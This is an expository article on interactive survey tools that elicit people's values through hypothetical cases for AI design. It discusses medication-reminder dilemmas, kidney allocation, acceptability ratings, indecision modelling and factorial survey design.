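# Interactive interfaces that elicit human values through hypothetical situations for AI design

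## What these tools are and what designers use them for

Interactive value-elicitation tools are computer programs that present hypothetical situations in words or pictures and record what a person finds acceptable or would choose. *Value elicitation* means finding out, by asking or observing, what people consider important in a given setting. Designers of AI systems use the answers to decide how a system should act when values conflict. Researchers have built such tools for kidney transplants, the ranking of COVID-19 patients, care robots and self-driving cars. The Moral Machine, which covers self-driving cars, is perhaps the largest such experiment.

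### A missed dose

In one hypothetical situation, an assistant in an elderly patient's home reminds her to take her medicine and uses sensors to detect whether she has. If she stops taking it, the assistant can stay silent, remind her again, or inform her doctor. Staying silent leaves the decision to her but may harm her health. Informing her doctor protects her health by taking the decision out of her hands. If she keeps ignoring the reminders, sending more has the same effect as staying silent, even though it looks like a compromise.

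In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) simulated a version of this case, which machine-ethics researchers call the medication dilemma. Their resident snoozes one reminder and acknowledges the next, but still doesn't take the medicine. The robot can log the lapse, remind her again, or report it to a care worker. They wrote six cases, varying the importance of the medicine (a painkiller, a blood-pressure drug, or insulin) and whether the resident had already missed two doses, and recorded an expert opinion for each. For the painkiller, the expert would log the lapse after some further reminders, whether or not she had missed earlier doses. For insulin, where a missed dose can kill, the expert would alert the care worker as soon as she acknowledged a reminder but didn't take the dose. For the blood-pressure drug, the expert would alert the care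 worker immediately if she had missed earlier doses, and later if she had not.

Designers cannot learn this by waiting for real patients to miss their insulin. Often the device does not exist yet. Liao and Muller (2019), in *Enabling Value Sensitive AI Systems through Participatory Design Fictions*, treat this problem as typical of AI because many of the technologies are not part of ordinary people's lives, so researchers have to supply the setting as fiction. Real cases can also be poor sources of considered judgement. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, describe a transplant surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to decide which patient would get a kidney, with no time to read the charts. A rested person judging an imagined case avoids those pressures but also faces no consequences.

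### From imagined cases to a design decision

Designers follow the same five steps even for tools that look quite different. They pick the factors, build the situations, record answers, fit a model or write a rule, and make a design decision. *AI Methods in Bioethics* (Skorburg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer, 2020) describes much the same sequence for kidney allocation.

A *factor* is a feature of the situation that the designer varies. Skorburg and colleagues find their factors by asking experts and laypeople which features of a patient ought to count. Most laypeople accepted age and time on the waiting list, most rejected race and religion, and they disagreed about mental health and criminal records. For the home assistant, the obvious factors are the danger of a missed dose and the number of doses missed. Others are easy to overlook, such as whether the patient agreed to reports beforehand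 and who receives them. The kind of device may matter too. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) analyses qualitative responses in which caregivers associated greater autonomy with robots that help people move, and more often judged robots that monitor vital signs negatively. Later analysis cannot recover the weight of a factor that the designers never varied.

Designers build the situations by combining factors. Three medicines and two histories make six cases. Adding prior agreement (yes or no) and two possible recipients of the report makes twenty-four, more than most people will read with care. Designers therefore favour cases in which the factors favour different options. Skorburg and colleagues give the example of a choice between a 34-year-old with two dependents who has three alcoholic drinks a day and a 46-year-old with one dependent and no history of drinking. The researchers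 would have learned little from the answer if one patient had been better placed on every factor.

The designer may then ask the respondent for an *acceptability judgement*, a verdict on one option taken alone ("is it acceptable for the assistant to inform the doctor?"), or for a *forced choice*, in which the respondent must pick one of the options shown. Ramanayake and Nallur used ratings to check the finished robot's conduct. They asked two ethicists to score it from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable). Of the 48 scores, 47 were between 3 and 5, and the other was a 2 for a robot that kept giving reminders. Two raters are very few, and they were told to consider each robot's programmed character, so a high score partly means that the robot behaved as configured.

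Designers use the answers to fit a *choice model*, a formula that gives the probability of each choice from the factors and the weights a person puts on them, or to write a rule, such as "if a missed dose can be fatal, inform the doctor at once". Some systems combine methods. Ramanayake and Nallur's robot starts with a fixed rule that it must report a resident who acknowledged a reminder but didn't take the medication. It also has a library of cases, each with an expert's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and looks up the three cases most similar to the current one. Three settings determine how much it favours autonomy, how much it favours wellbeing, and how much risk it will take. It breaks the rule only if the library supports doing so and the settings allow it.

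Designers still have to make the design decision themselves, even with a model. Two care homes could agree on every answer in the library and still choose different settings, one accepting more risk for the sake of residents' independence. A harder case arises when people say that race should not affect who gets a kidney, but a model of their choices shows that it does. Skorburg and colleagues, who raise this case, would change the model so that it ignores race. That is sensible, but it is a moral judgement about which evidence should prevail, and people's choices alone do not settle it.

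### Values and preferences

Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, define a value as what is important to people in their lives, with an emphasis on ethics and morality. A preference is narrower, since it ranks one option above another in a given case. The patient with the missed dose may prefer getting a reminder to having a message sent to her doctor. This may be because she wants to run her own affairs, dislikes other people knowing what she takes, or worries about the cost of a visit. Stricter limits on who reads the message might satisfy her if her concern is privacy, but would not if it is independence. A designer who has recorded only her preference cannot tell which change to make.

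According to Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, most widely deployed AI systems rest on the assumption that following people's preferences also means following their values. Li collects several objections to this assumption. Preferences can be fleeting or misinformed, and people adapt them to limited circumstances, so someone who has never had much say over her own care may stop asking for it. Adding up individual preferences can also obscure a group's norms. For example, nurses may put holistic care and advocacy for the patient first while physicians concentrate on diagnosis and treatment, and an average of their preferences describes neither profession.

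Evidence of people's preferences comes from what they say they want (*stated preferences*) and what they do (*revealed preferences*). The patient may tell an interviewer that she wants her doctor informed and then switch the reports off. She may still want her doctor informed but have switched them off because each report led to a bill. Li points out more generally that constraints and trade-offs can separate what people do from what they value. Philosophers and economists therefore add *ideal preferences*, the ones a person would have if rational and fully informed, which nobody can observe directly.

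Answers to hypothetical situations are stated preferences, and they don't determine who actually gets a kidney. But as with real conduct, a researcher can infer a person's priorities from a pattern of choices without asking for them outright. Skorburg and colleagues can therefore compare the features people say should matter with the features that seem to drive their choices on the screen. Both come from what people tell a researcher, first in general terms and then about particular cases. A gap between them is worth knowing about, but it doesn't show what the same people would do on a hospital ward.

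### The place of these tools in value-sensitive design

Value-sensitive design is a method, under development since the 1990s, that takes account of the values of everyone a technology affects. It combines three kinds of investigation. Conceptual work examines what is at stake and for whom, such as what autonomy means for a patient who doesn't remember that she has forgotten something. Empirical work studies people and the setting in which they will encounter the technology. Technical work examines the technology itself, including whether the assistant's sensors can tell a forgotten dose from a refused one. Interfaces built on hypothetical situations belong mainly to the empirical part. They take their factors from the conceptual part, and their results are of little use unless the technology can act on them. If the sensors cannot tell forgetting from refusal, the assistant cannot handle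 the two differently, even if people want it to.

A *stakeholder* is anyone who uses a system (a direct stakeholder) or is affected by its use (an indirect one). For the home assistant, the patient is a direct stakeholder, and a visitor whose movements its sensors pick up is an indirect one. Results can depend on who is asked and on the role in which they answer. In *Investigating the Potential of In-Home Devices for Improving Medication Adherence*, Lee, Tullio and colleagues showed storyboards of a reminder system to 28 people in five focus groups. In one storyboard, a man misses his medicine and gets a phone call from his daughter, whom he has chosen as the person the system notifies. Participants called such notification an invasion of privacy when they thought of themselves as the patient, but many of the same people thought it would bring peace of mind when they thought as caregivers.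 One woman, whose mother had wanted to live alone, would have liked an alert after three missed doses in a row. Results from a tool that asks every respondent to answer as the worried daughter will therefore favor more reporting than results from one that asks them to answer as the patient.

Professionals and the public differ in a similar way. Transplant centres mostly weigh medical compatibility, age, health, organ quality and waiting time. Many people in the surveys that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg draw on would add the number of dependents, a record of violent crime, and misbehaviour that caused the disease. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue that public concerns may be valid even where experts do not share them, though they do not claim that the public is right about these factors. They also argue that the public pays for public hospitals, and that hospitals which ignore its values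 risk misunderstanding.

Value-sensitive design uses *value scenarios*, stories about a technology in use that draw attention to indirect stakeholders, widespread adoption and long-term effects. A value scenario for the home assistant might follow a family for five years, until insurers begin to ask for the log. Such stories reveal values that nobody had listed, whereas the short cases in an interface measure how people weigh values already on the list. Liao and Muller propose starting with unfinished stories that participants complete and moving to tightly defined scenarios that suit quantitative study. When they wrote, they had tried the unfinished stories with only six individual volunteers and one short workshop. They also report a criticism that the early list of twelve values that value-sensitive design recommended leaned towards Western and liberal ones, a bias that designers will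 inherit if they take their factors from such a list.

Friedman and colleagues argue for using imagined cases, rather than only asking people what they value, because people hold concepts they cannot directly reflect on. Few respondents can define privacy, but most can say whether a particular camera in a particular room is "all right or not all right". The interviewer then asks "Why?", sometimes more than once. In their example, an older person objects to a video system that would let the family watch the home. When asked why, the person is comfortable with the family knowing that visitors come, but not with them knowing who the visitors are. Asked again, the person mentions a possible new friend who is none of the family's business. A designer who heard only the objection would have removed the camera, but one who knows the reasons can consider a system that reports visits without identifying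 the visitors.

Friedman and colleagues also describe a method for turning reactions into a decision, which they call value dams and flows. Designers first discard any option to which even a small share of stakeholders strongly objects, then favour the remaining options that many people like. Studies have set the threshold for discarding an option at about 7 to 10 per cent, though the right figure is an open question. Suppose 70 of 100 patients welcome automatic reports to the doctor and 12 strongly object. A majority vote would adopt the reports, but this method would reject them because the strong objections exceed the threshold. Designers who use it need to measure how strongly people object, which a simple choice between two options does not record.

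### What a screen adds and what it removes

A printed questionnaire usually gives everyone the same few cases, but a program can draw the factors at random for each respondent. When chance decides whether the imagined patient takes insulin or a painkiller, a difference in the answers cannot be due to some other detail that tends to accompany insulin. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) notes that the Moral Machine's researchers used this randomization to estimate each feature's effect without assuming any formula for people's preferences.

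A program can also choose each question based on earlier answers, which is called *adaptive questioning*. Someone who rejects reports to the doctor even for insulin will almost certainly reject them for painkillers, so the program can ask about something else. As *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) explains, the aim is to learn how a person's choices depend on the factors from as few questions as possible. Simpler branching is useful too. The online survey in *Assessing the Acceptability of a Humanoid Robot for Alzheimer's Disease* (2021) opened with a three-minute video of the robot, then gave people with dementia 11 statements to rate and caregivers and others 32 questions. A paper form could include the same branching with an instruction to skip ahead, but it could not show the video or calculate the next question.

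An interface's layout alone affects how much data a session yields. Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, complains that AI researchers tend to treat the interface as an implementation detail. His example is InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model whose annotators ranked several answers at once. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairwise comparisons, which would otherwise take 36 separate questions. However, comparisons from one ranking are closely correlated, so they carry less information than 36 independent ones.

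Another benefit is that a program can immediately show respondents a summary of their answers and let them correct it. Such feedback needs care, because Chan and colleagues found in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* that even fake feedback presented as an AI's assessment shifted people's judgements about kidneys.

Designers can send an online survey out through social media and collect more answers than focus groups provide, at little cost per answer. The focus groups on medicine reminders took about two and a half hours each, or some 70 hours of participants' time for 28 people, and each participant received a $100 gift check. However, more answers do not make a sample fairer. The dementia-robot survey was in English and reached people through social networks, email and mailing lists. Frail patients who live alone with a home assistant are probably among the people these channels reach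 least.

The main drawback of fixed choices is that respondents cannot change the question. Lee and colleagues had planned to show medicine reminders on the television. Their participants pointed out that guests and children look at the television too, and proposed a plain picture of a bell, which would mean nothing to anyone else. Others imagined a reminder that sticks to the refrigerator like a magnet. Participants could not have suggested the bell by choosing among three buttons marked "stay silent", "remind" and "inform the doctor". A text box at the end of a survey lets respondents add some of these ideas, but it doesn't let designers ask follow-up questions, and Liao and Muller found live interviews effective for drawing out the reasoning behind choices. In a group, a confident speaker can sway the others, which is not a risk when people answer alone at a screen. But if the designers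 have missed the option people would want, asking more people to choose among the same three will not reveal it.

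## Acceptability, choice and indecision

A respondent who dislikes every option still has to choose one. If she chooses "inform the doctor", the designer cannot distinguish her from someone who thinks informing the doctor is a good idea, or from someone who agonised and could as easily have chosen the other option. A tool can separate these people by asking whether each option is acceptable and by letting respondents report *indecision*, an inability to pick because reasons conflict or because neither option matters to them.

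### Orders and limits

Suppose that Nora and Paul each rate two ways of handling a missed dose, on a scale from -3 (completely unacceptable) to +3 (completely acceptable). Nora gives "inform the doctor" -1 and "inform the family" -2. Paul gives them +2 and +1. Both would choose the doctor, and both rate that option one point higher, but Nora finds neither option acceptable. An assistant built on their choices would inform Nora's doctor against her wishes, when she might have welcomed an option she wasn't offered, such as a call from a nurse.

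A designer can learn how a person ranks options from their choices, but needs a separate acceptability judgement to learn which options the person finds acceptable. Nora could rank ten options from best to worst, and the designer still would not know where on the list she stops finding them acceptable. This limit matters for any method that rules options out, such as value dams.

Ratings also have weaknesses. If Paul gives both options +2, the designer has no reason to prefer either. People also use scales differently, so Nora's -1 may express as much dislike as another person's -3. And unlike a choice, a rating doesn't make the respondent give anything up. She can give top marks both to an assistant that never tells anyone about her health and to one that never lets a missed dose go unnoticed, though no assistant could do both.

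The two kinds of question also differ in whether respondents can compare options. Psychologists call rating one option at a time *separate evaluation* and judging options side by side *joint evaluation*. Suppose one report reaches a patient's doctor within four hours and doesn't name her medicine, while another arrives in ten minutes and names it. Four hours is hard to judge alone, so when she rates each report separately she may attend to something easier to judge, such as whether it names her medicine. When she sees both reports together, four hours looks long. She could therefore rate the slow, discreet report higher but choose the fast one, without having changed her mind about privacy or safety. Designers should ask which kind of evaluation is closer to the real situation, since a patient lives with one assistant at a time but a care home buying assistants compares several.

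### Which uses of AI people accept

*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent set of acceptability judgements about AI. The researchers recruited 600 people in the United States, representative by sex, age and political affiliation, and kept 589 after excluding those who failed attention checks, answered too quickly or looked like bots. The survey covered 100 uses of AI, half personal and half organisational, including 20 about how people treat AI systems. Each participant rated 12 randomly drawn uses from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), with 4 as the neutral point, so about 70 people rated each use. Participants found letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons the least acceptable use, with an average rating of 1.31, and thanking an AI assistant and treating it with courtesy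 the most acceptable, at 6.01.

Real participants also gave answers like Nora's. They rated forcing an AI system beyond its safety parameters at 1.61 and feeding one false data to bias its results at 1.50. From a forced choice between the two, the designer would have learned which one participants preferred, but not that they rejected both.

Before rating acceptability, participants ticked which of five qualities applied to each use: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or likely to reduce accountability. Eriksson and colleagues chose these five from twelve candidates in a pilot study, then predicted each use's average acceptability from the share of people who ticked each quality. For personal uses, the predicted rating starts at 3.90. It rises by 2.72 times the share who see a benefit and falls by 1.04 times the share who see a risk, 1.16 times the share who see dishonesty,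 1.59 times the share who find the use unnatural, and 0.11 times the share who think it reduces accountability. Suppose 60 per cent see a benefit in some use, 40 per cent see a risk, 30 per cent find it unnatural, and nobody ticks the other two qualities. The formula predicts 4.6, on the acceptable side of neutral. If 80 per cent find it unnatural and the other shares stay the same, the prediction drops to 3.8, on the unacceptable side.

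The five qualities predicted 91.4 per cent of the variation in average acceptability across the 100 uses, with each use predicted from the other 99. Risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6 per cent. These figures probably overstate how well the qualities predict acceptability, because the same people ticked the boxes and gave the ratings. Someone who disliked a use from the start may have ticked "risky" because of that dislike. Eriksson and colleagues therefore recalculated each quality by averaging the views of people who accepted the use and people who rejected it, so that a use could not look risky merely because more people disliked it. The qualities then predicted 46.6 per cent. The two groups mostly agreed about which uses were risky (a correlation of 0.69) but hardly agreed about which were beneficial (0.20).

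These predictions all concern averages. Differences between uses accounted for only 36.7 per cent of the variation in individual ratings, and the rest came from differences between people and from noise. A designer can use the framework to guess which features of a home assistant will meet resistance, but not what a particular patient will accept.

Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, asked 197 people whether certain AI applications should be developed and whether they would use them, and the two answers did not always match. One hundred participants judged an AI doing five jobs (lawyer, elementary school teacher, IT support specialist, interviewer for government benefits, telemarketer), and 97 judged five personal health tools, from recipe swaps to medical advice. For each application, participants answered yes or no to whether it should be developed, gave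 a reason, and named a condition that would change their mind. They then answered whether they would use it, and rated their confidence in both answers from 1 to 5.

Judging by the averages, 84 per cent of people thought the personal tools should be developed and about three-quarters would use them. For the professional uses, both figures were 59 per cent. The two figures differed more in individual cases. About 63 per cent thought the telemarketer should be developed, but only 46 per cent would use it. More people would use the teacher (43 per cent) than thought it should be developed (38 per cent). The same people answered both questions minutes apart, so a wish to look consistent should have narrowed these gaps.

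People answering "should it exist?" judge a technology for everyone, while people answering "would you use it?" predict their own behavior. Neither question involves choosing between two options, so comparing the answers gives only a rough guide to how acceptability and forced choice differ. The two questions may also have put people in different roles. A person asked whether a telemarketing AI should exist can think of the firm that saves money or the workers who lose their jobs, while a person asked about using its service probably imagines answering the phone. The same ambiguity would arise with a tool for the home assistant if it asked users "should the assistant be able to inform the doctor?" and designers interpreted a yes as "I would leave this switched on".

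The limits people set are often conditional. One participant would accept the benefits interviewer if it only read and screened applications and a human made the decisions. Mun and colleagues used a language model to sort the conditions people named, and checked it against 100 answers that people had labelled. Of the conditions, 53 per cent concerned how well the system works and 42 per cent concerned effects on society, such as lost jobs. Participants who were not men were less willing to see the professional uses developed, by the equivalent of about 24 percentage points. People who scored higher on AI ethics were also less accepting. Frequent users of generative AI were more accepting, so a survey that recruits mostly enthusiasts will overstate how accepting people are.

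Participants split almost evenly on the AI lawyer, with 52 per cent in favour. Mun and colleagues also multiplied each answer by the participant's confidence, giving a scale from -5 to +5. The lawyer's scores averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 4.0, so a typical participant was firmly for it or firmly against it. The yes-or-no answers alone could not have shown a designer whether people disagreed firmly or were individually unsure, because either can produce an even split.

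### What people do when they may decline to choose

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when respondents may decline to choose. They wrote 15 questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney, and described the patients by age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. Sixty people had to choose a patient. Another 62 could instead answer "flip a coin to decide who receives the kidney", and did so in 275 of 930 responses (30 per cent).

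Two simple ways of handling the coin flips both failed to reproduce the forced group's choices. One is to discard them, and the other is to count each as half a vote for each patient, treating the patients as about equal. In the forced group, the more popular patient got 83 per cent of the votes (751 of 900). Among people who could decline, that patient gets 89 per cent if the coin flips are discarded and 77 per cent if they are split. If the two groups were alike, about 71 per cent of the people who flipped a coin would have chosen the more popular patient when forced, a weaker preference than the 89 per cent among those who chose.

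Allowing voters to decline to choose can change the result. In an example from McElfresh and colleagues, option X beats option Y by 10 votes to 6 when everyone must choose. When the same voters may decline, X gets 4 votes, Y gets 5 and 7 people are undecided. Splitting the undecided votes evenly makes Y the winner by 8.5 to 7.5. Which option the group prefers depends on why the seven didn't choose.

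McElfresh and colleagues turn the possible reasons into formulas. Each treats a person as giving a score to option 1, to option 2 and to "cannot decide". Chance disturbs the scores a little, and the person gives whichever answer then scores highest. The probability of being undecided is

*P*(undecided) = exp(*S*₀) / [exp(*S*₀) + exp(*S*₁) + exp(*S*₂)],

where *S*₀ is the score for "cannot decide" and *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the scores for the options. The explanations differ in how they set the scores. In the table, λ is a threshold that varies from person to person. The last two columns apply each formula to Nora (-1 and -2) and Paul (+2 and +1), with λ set to zero. For the conflict row, the example assumes that both of them find the doctor better by two points on safety and the family better by one point on privacy.

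| Reason for indecision | Score of an option | Score of "cannot decide" | Nora undecided | Paul undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The options are too similar | Its value minus the other's | λ | 24% | 24% |
| The options are too different | Its value minus the other's | Twice the gap, minus λ | 71% | 71% |
| Neither option is good enough | Its own value | λ | 67% | 9% |
| Both options are good | Its own value | Twice the lower value, minus λ | 4% | 42% |
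| Each option is better in some respect | Its smallest advantage on any factor | λ | 67% | 67% |

McElfresh and colleagues admit that the second row is counter-intuitive and include it for completeness. The rows on good and bad options are more useful to a designer, since Nora and Paul press the same button for different reasons. If people hold back because no option is good enough, an undecided answer is probably Nora's and calls for a new option. If they hold back because both options are attractive, it is probably Paul's, and either option will do.

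The formulas also show how a forced choice can hide differences between people. McElfresh and colleagues suppose that undecided people who have to answer either think again until they reach a preference or pick at random. If Nora and Paul are undecided when neither option is good enough, and they think again, each picks the doctor 73 per cent of the time. Their forced answers are then statistically identical, however many similar questions they answer. If they pick at random instead, Nora's figure falls to 58 per cent and Paul's to 71 per cent, so some difference remains, but it looks like carelessness on Nora's part.

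The experiment's wording may not separate different reasons for choosing a coin flip. McElfresh and colleagues treat the flip as a preference not to decide, but some people may decide on it because they believe that two patients who both need a kidney deserve equal chances. Others may not want to "play god" and would be glad if a doctor chose. A home assistant's designer would need to distinguish these groups, because only the first is asking for a random choice.

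### What no single case can show

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, identify two assumptions behind forced comparisons: that a person's verdicts on single cases are enough to work out how she wants a system to behave overall, and that she can always reach a verdict. They start from the idea that one person holds several *priorities*, such as saving as many people as possible, protecting her family, and spreading harm fairly. Each priority gives a ranking of whole *decision rules*, which specify what the system will do in every possible case.

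Some priorities can be applied to one case at a time. A respondent who wants to save as many people as possible can look at one crash, count the people on each side and answer, regardless of what the car does in other crashes. Whether harm is shared fairly, however, depends on what the car does across all crashes. Suppose a respondent wants no group to bear more than its share of the harm from self-driving cars, and 60 per cent of people on the road belong to group A and 40 per cent to group B. There are two equally common kinds of crash, and in each the car must endanger a member of one group or the other. If asked who should bear the harm in the first kind, she can only reply that it depends on who bears it in the second, because the two kinds should endanger different groups.

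The interface does not accept "it depends", so she has to settle on something. Flanigan and Si assume that she weighs up what the rule might do elsewhere, for instance by averaging over the possibilities. They score a rule on this priority by squaring the gap between each group's actual and proper share of harm and adding the squares, so a lower total is better. Putting all the harm on B costs 0.72, all on A costs 0.32, and one crash each costs 0.02. If the other crash falls on B, choosing A here improves the total by 0.70. If the other crash falls on A, choosing B improves it by only 0.30. On average she leans towards A. The same reasoning applies to the second kind of crash, so she answers A again. A designer who takes both answers at face value builds a car that always endangers group A, which is close to the opposite of what she wanted. (Flanigan and Si's own version shares out goods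 between two people, but the arithmetic is the same.)

With two groups of equal size, the pulls towards A and B cancel exactly, and her answers show no sign of the priority. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of single cases can then never reveal how much weight she puts on it, however many she answers. In one of their examples, a person must assign two goods, each to a relative or to a stranger. She gives equality 90 per cent of the weight and family 10 per cent. Her concern for equality cancels out of every question, so only her concern for family shows in her answers, and the fitted model gives both goods to the relative. That rule scores 0.10 by her own priorities, while giving one good to each recipient scores 0.95.

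This part of the work is mathematical and involves no respondents. Real people may not average over everything a car might do elsewhere. Someone who has just directed three crashes in a row at group A might direct the fourth at group B to even things out, and a designer would probably interpret the change as inconsistency. Flanigan and Si suggest that this may explain some of the inconsistency in comparison data. But the central point does not depend on how people average. If the right answer to one case depends on the other cases, people cannot properly answer a question that omits them.

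The obvious remedy is to ask about the whole rule. A tool could show the respondent two summaries, one in which group A bears 80 per cent of the harm and fewer people die, and one in which each group bears its share and more people die. Flanigan and Si propose a more ambitious method, which they call *priority-aware learning*. The respondent first describes in words how the system should and should not behave. She then answers comparisons and explains her answers, which may bring up further priorities. The program interprets every comparison using the full list of priorities. The weak step is turning a priority such as "no group should bear more than its share" into a formula, because several formulas fit the sentence. Where a priority cancels out completely, as equality does between the relative and the stranger, even this method needs questions other than comparisons of single cases.

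### Conflict and indifference

The second assumption, that people can always decide, fails when they are conflicted or indifferent. Flanigan and Si illustrate conflict with a trolley that will hit either the respondent's mother or 1,000 strangers, which gives the respondent strong reasons on both sides. Their example of indifference is a trolley that will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, where the respondent has hardly any reason to choose either.

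To model this, they keep two totals instead of one, adding up the weights of the priorities that favour each option separately. If the sum of the totals is below a threshold, the person is indifferent. If the sum passes that threshold but the gap between the totals, as a fraction of the sum, is below a second threshold, she is in conflict. Otherwise she can decide. For example, if both thresholds are 0.25, the family priority might give 0.40 in favour of saving the mother and the number of lives 0.45 in favour of the strangers. The sum is 0.85 and the gap is 0.05, less than the 0.21 (a quarter of the sum) needed for a decision, so she is in conflict. For the sandwich and the bag, totals of 0.01 and 0.02 sum to 0.03, so she is indifferent.

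The models designers usually fit to forced choices, including the widely used Bradley-Terry model, keep only the gap. They would record 0.05 for the mother and 0.01 for the sandwich, making both look like similar close calls. Flanigan and Si prove that these models are exactly the special case of their own model in which every priority breaks down into single cases and both thresholds are zero, so that nobody is ever indifferent or torn.

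Flanigan and Si define the two states, indifference and conflict, more narrowly than McElfresh and colleagues do. Their indifference is close to the explanation that neither option is good enough, and their conflict combines two others, that both options are attractive and that they are too similar in value. More importantly, Flanigan and Si derive indecision from competing priorities, whereas McElfresh and colleagues mostly start from an overall value for each option.

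Some evidence suggests that people experience this conflict when they answer. Flanigan and Si read 20 interview transcripts from an earlier study, in which each participant talked through three decisions about which patient should get a kidney. One participant had to choose between a patient who would live 10 more years and had a dependent, and one who would live 20 more years and had none. The participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Flanigan and Si looked for signs such as hedging, self-correction and going back and forth, and found at least one in 18 transcripts. In 8 of those, the signs appeared in at least two of the three decisions. People also hedge and correct themselves in ordinary speech, so 18 is probably an overestimate of how many participants were truly torn, and the 8 transcripts with signs in more than one decision are more convincing evidence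 of conflict.

### What forcing an answer costs

Flanigan and Si then used simulated respondents to estimate what a designer loses by forcing an answer. In each decision, a rule picks one of five candidates, each described by five features. The researchers drew 40 random sets of weights to represent 40 people's true priorities. A program tried to recover each set from forced comparisons, using Bayesian active learning to select the questions expected to reduce uncertainty most. When a simulated person could decide, she answered according to her weights, with some noise. When she was conflicted or indifferent, she tossed a coin, went by her most important feature alone, or picked the candidate most like herself.

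| How undecided people answer | Average loss per decision | Loss on the worst decision |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Go by the most important feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| Pick the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average loss is the share of the typical gap between best and worst candidate that the fitted rule gives up. The worst-decision figure is the rule's largest loss on a single decision, as a share of the largest such gap that any decision could offer. Forcing an answer therefore loses little on average. The fitted rule usually picks the right candidate or a close second, even though the errors in its weights are 14 to 24 per cent of the largest possible. Forced choices may be good enough for ranking candidates sensibly most of the time, but they may not be if a care home plans to publish the weights as a statement of what its residents value, or if a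 single bad decision could kill someone. The habit of favouring people like oneself caused the largest losses, both on average and in the worst case, and it would be hard to spot in real data.

In a second set of simulations, respondents could report that they were undecided, and the program used those answers. With both thresholds at 0.4, the program's total error across the five weights, which can be at most 2, fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions and was 0.014 after 100. A program that received only forced choices still had an error of 0.16 after 100 questions, even though its simulated respondents answered exactly as its model assumed. A program that let respondents decline to choose but discarded those answers had the highest error, 0.34, because it lost the information from close calls.

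A program can learn from the answer "I can't decide". If a respondent is torn between a patient with two dependents and a patient twenty years younger, then two dependents matter about as much to her as twenty years. A firm answer would have shown only which mattered more. People might sit through twenty-five questions, but not a hundred. The advantage disappeared only when the simulated respondents were undecided on most questions.

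Separate buttons for conflict and indifference barely affected how quickly the program learned, but the distinction is still useful to designers. If many patients are indifferent between two wordings of a reminder, the designer can choose the cheaper one. But if many are torn about reports to the doctor, the designer needs to address a moral difficulty, perhaps by letting each patient decide in advance.

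Some researchers use language models to stand in for human respondents, which risks losing people's indecision, among other things. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) put 14 of McElfresh and colleagues' kidney questions to eight language models released in 2024 and 2025, 60 times each. People chose the less popular patient 17 per cent of the time, and the models did so between 0.2 and 6 per cent of the time. That comparison is a little unfair, because it sets repeated answers from one model against answers from many different people, and one person asked the same questions 60 times might not vary much either. The models' lack of indecision is harder to attribute to this difference. When Dickerson and colleagues added options such as flipping a coin, the models rarely took them. Further training on a small set of human decisions made the models express more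 indecision, but not in the same way as people. A designer who tests a questionnaire on such models will therefore get confident answers to questions that people find hard to decide.

### The case for forced choice

Forced choice remains the usual format because it takes one click, needs little explanation, and gives the designer a usable answer from every respondent. It also resembles the choice the device faces. When a patient has missed her insulin, the assistant has to pick an option, even if that option is to do nothing. If people who would rather not choose still lean one way, as the kidney figures suggest, the designer may want to know which.

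Real respondents may also press a button marked "I can't decide" to avoid the effort of thinking, and the program would then wrongly treat the choice as a close one for them. Flanigan and Si acknowledge this possibility, since the people in their simulations report indecision honestly apart from some noise. If many real respondents used the button this way, the gains in the simulations would shrink and might vanish. The simulations also let the program choose its questions, and Flanigan and Si expect reports of indecision to be less useful when it draws questions at random.

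The kidney experiment cannot show how much of the 30 per cent was shirking. Questions with a seemingly obvious answer, such as a choice between a 32-year-old and an otherwise identical 90-year-old, are an unreliable test for it, because someone who thinks age should not count will flip a coin on principle. The same problem arises with patients who differ only in whether they have dependents. A follow-up question works better. After "I can't decide", the interface can ask whether the options seem equally good, whether both seem wrong, whether the difference between them should not count, or whether the respondent would rather someone else decided. It can then ask which option she would pick if she had to. The designer gets both the forced answer and the reason for her reluctance, and declining is no longer the quickest way to the next screen.

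## How hypothetical situations are built and shown

An answer to a hypothetical situation applies only to that situation, but a designer wants to know which of its features led to the answer. Suppose every respondent reads the same story, in which a patient who lives alone has missed her insulin, and most say the assistant should call her doctor. They may have answered this way because she missed her insulin or because she lives alone. The designer has to vary the story to find out which, because asking more people about the same version won't separate the two reasons.

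### Factors, levels and impossible cases

In a *factorial design*, the designer lists the factors, gives each a few possible values (its *levels*), and builds situations by combining them. Sociologists call the method a factorial survey, and political scientists call it conjoint analysis. For the home assistant, the factors might be the medicine (painkiller, blood-pressure drug or insulin), earlier missed doses (none or two), the household (the patient lives alone or with her son), and the person informed (her doctor or the son she lives with). These combine in 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 ways. A program draws combinations at random and puts each into a template sentence.

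| Medicine | Earlier missed doses | Household | Person informed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin | None | Lives alone | Doctor | Keep |
| Painkiller | Two | Lives with son | Son | Keep |
| Blood-pressure drug | None | Lives with son | Doctor | Keep |
| Insulin | Two | Lives with son | Son | Keep |
| Painkiller | None | Lives alone | Son she lives with | Discard |

The last row is impossible because a patient who lives alone has no son at home to inform. Six of the 24 combinations are impossible for this reason, which leaves 18.

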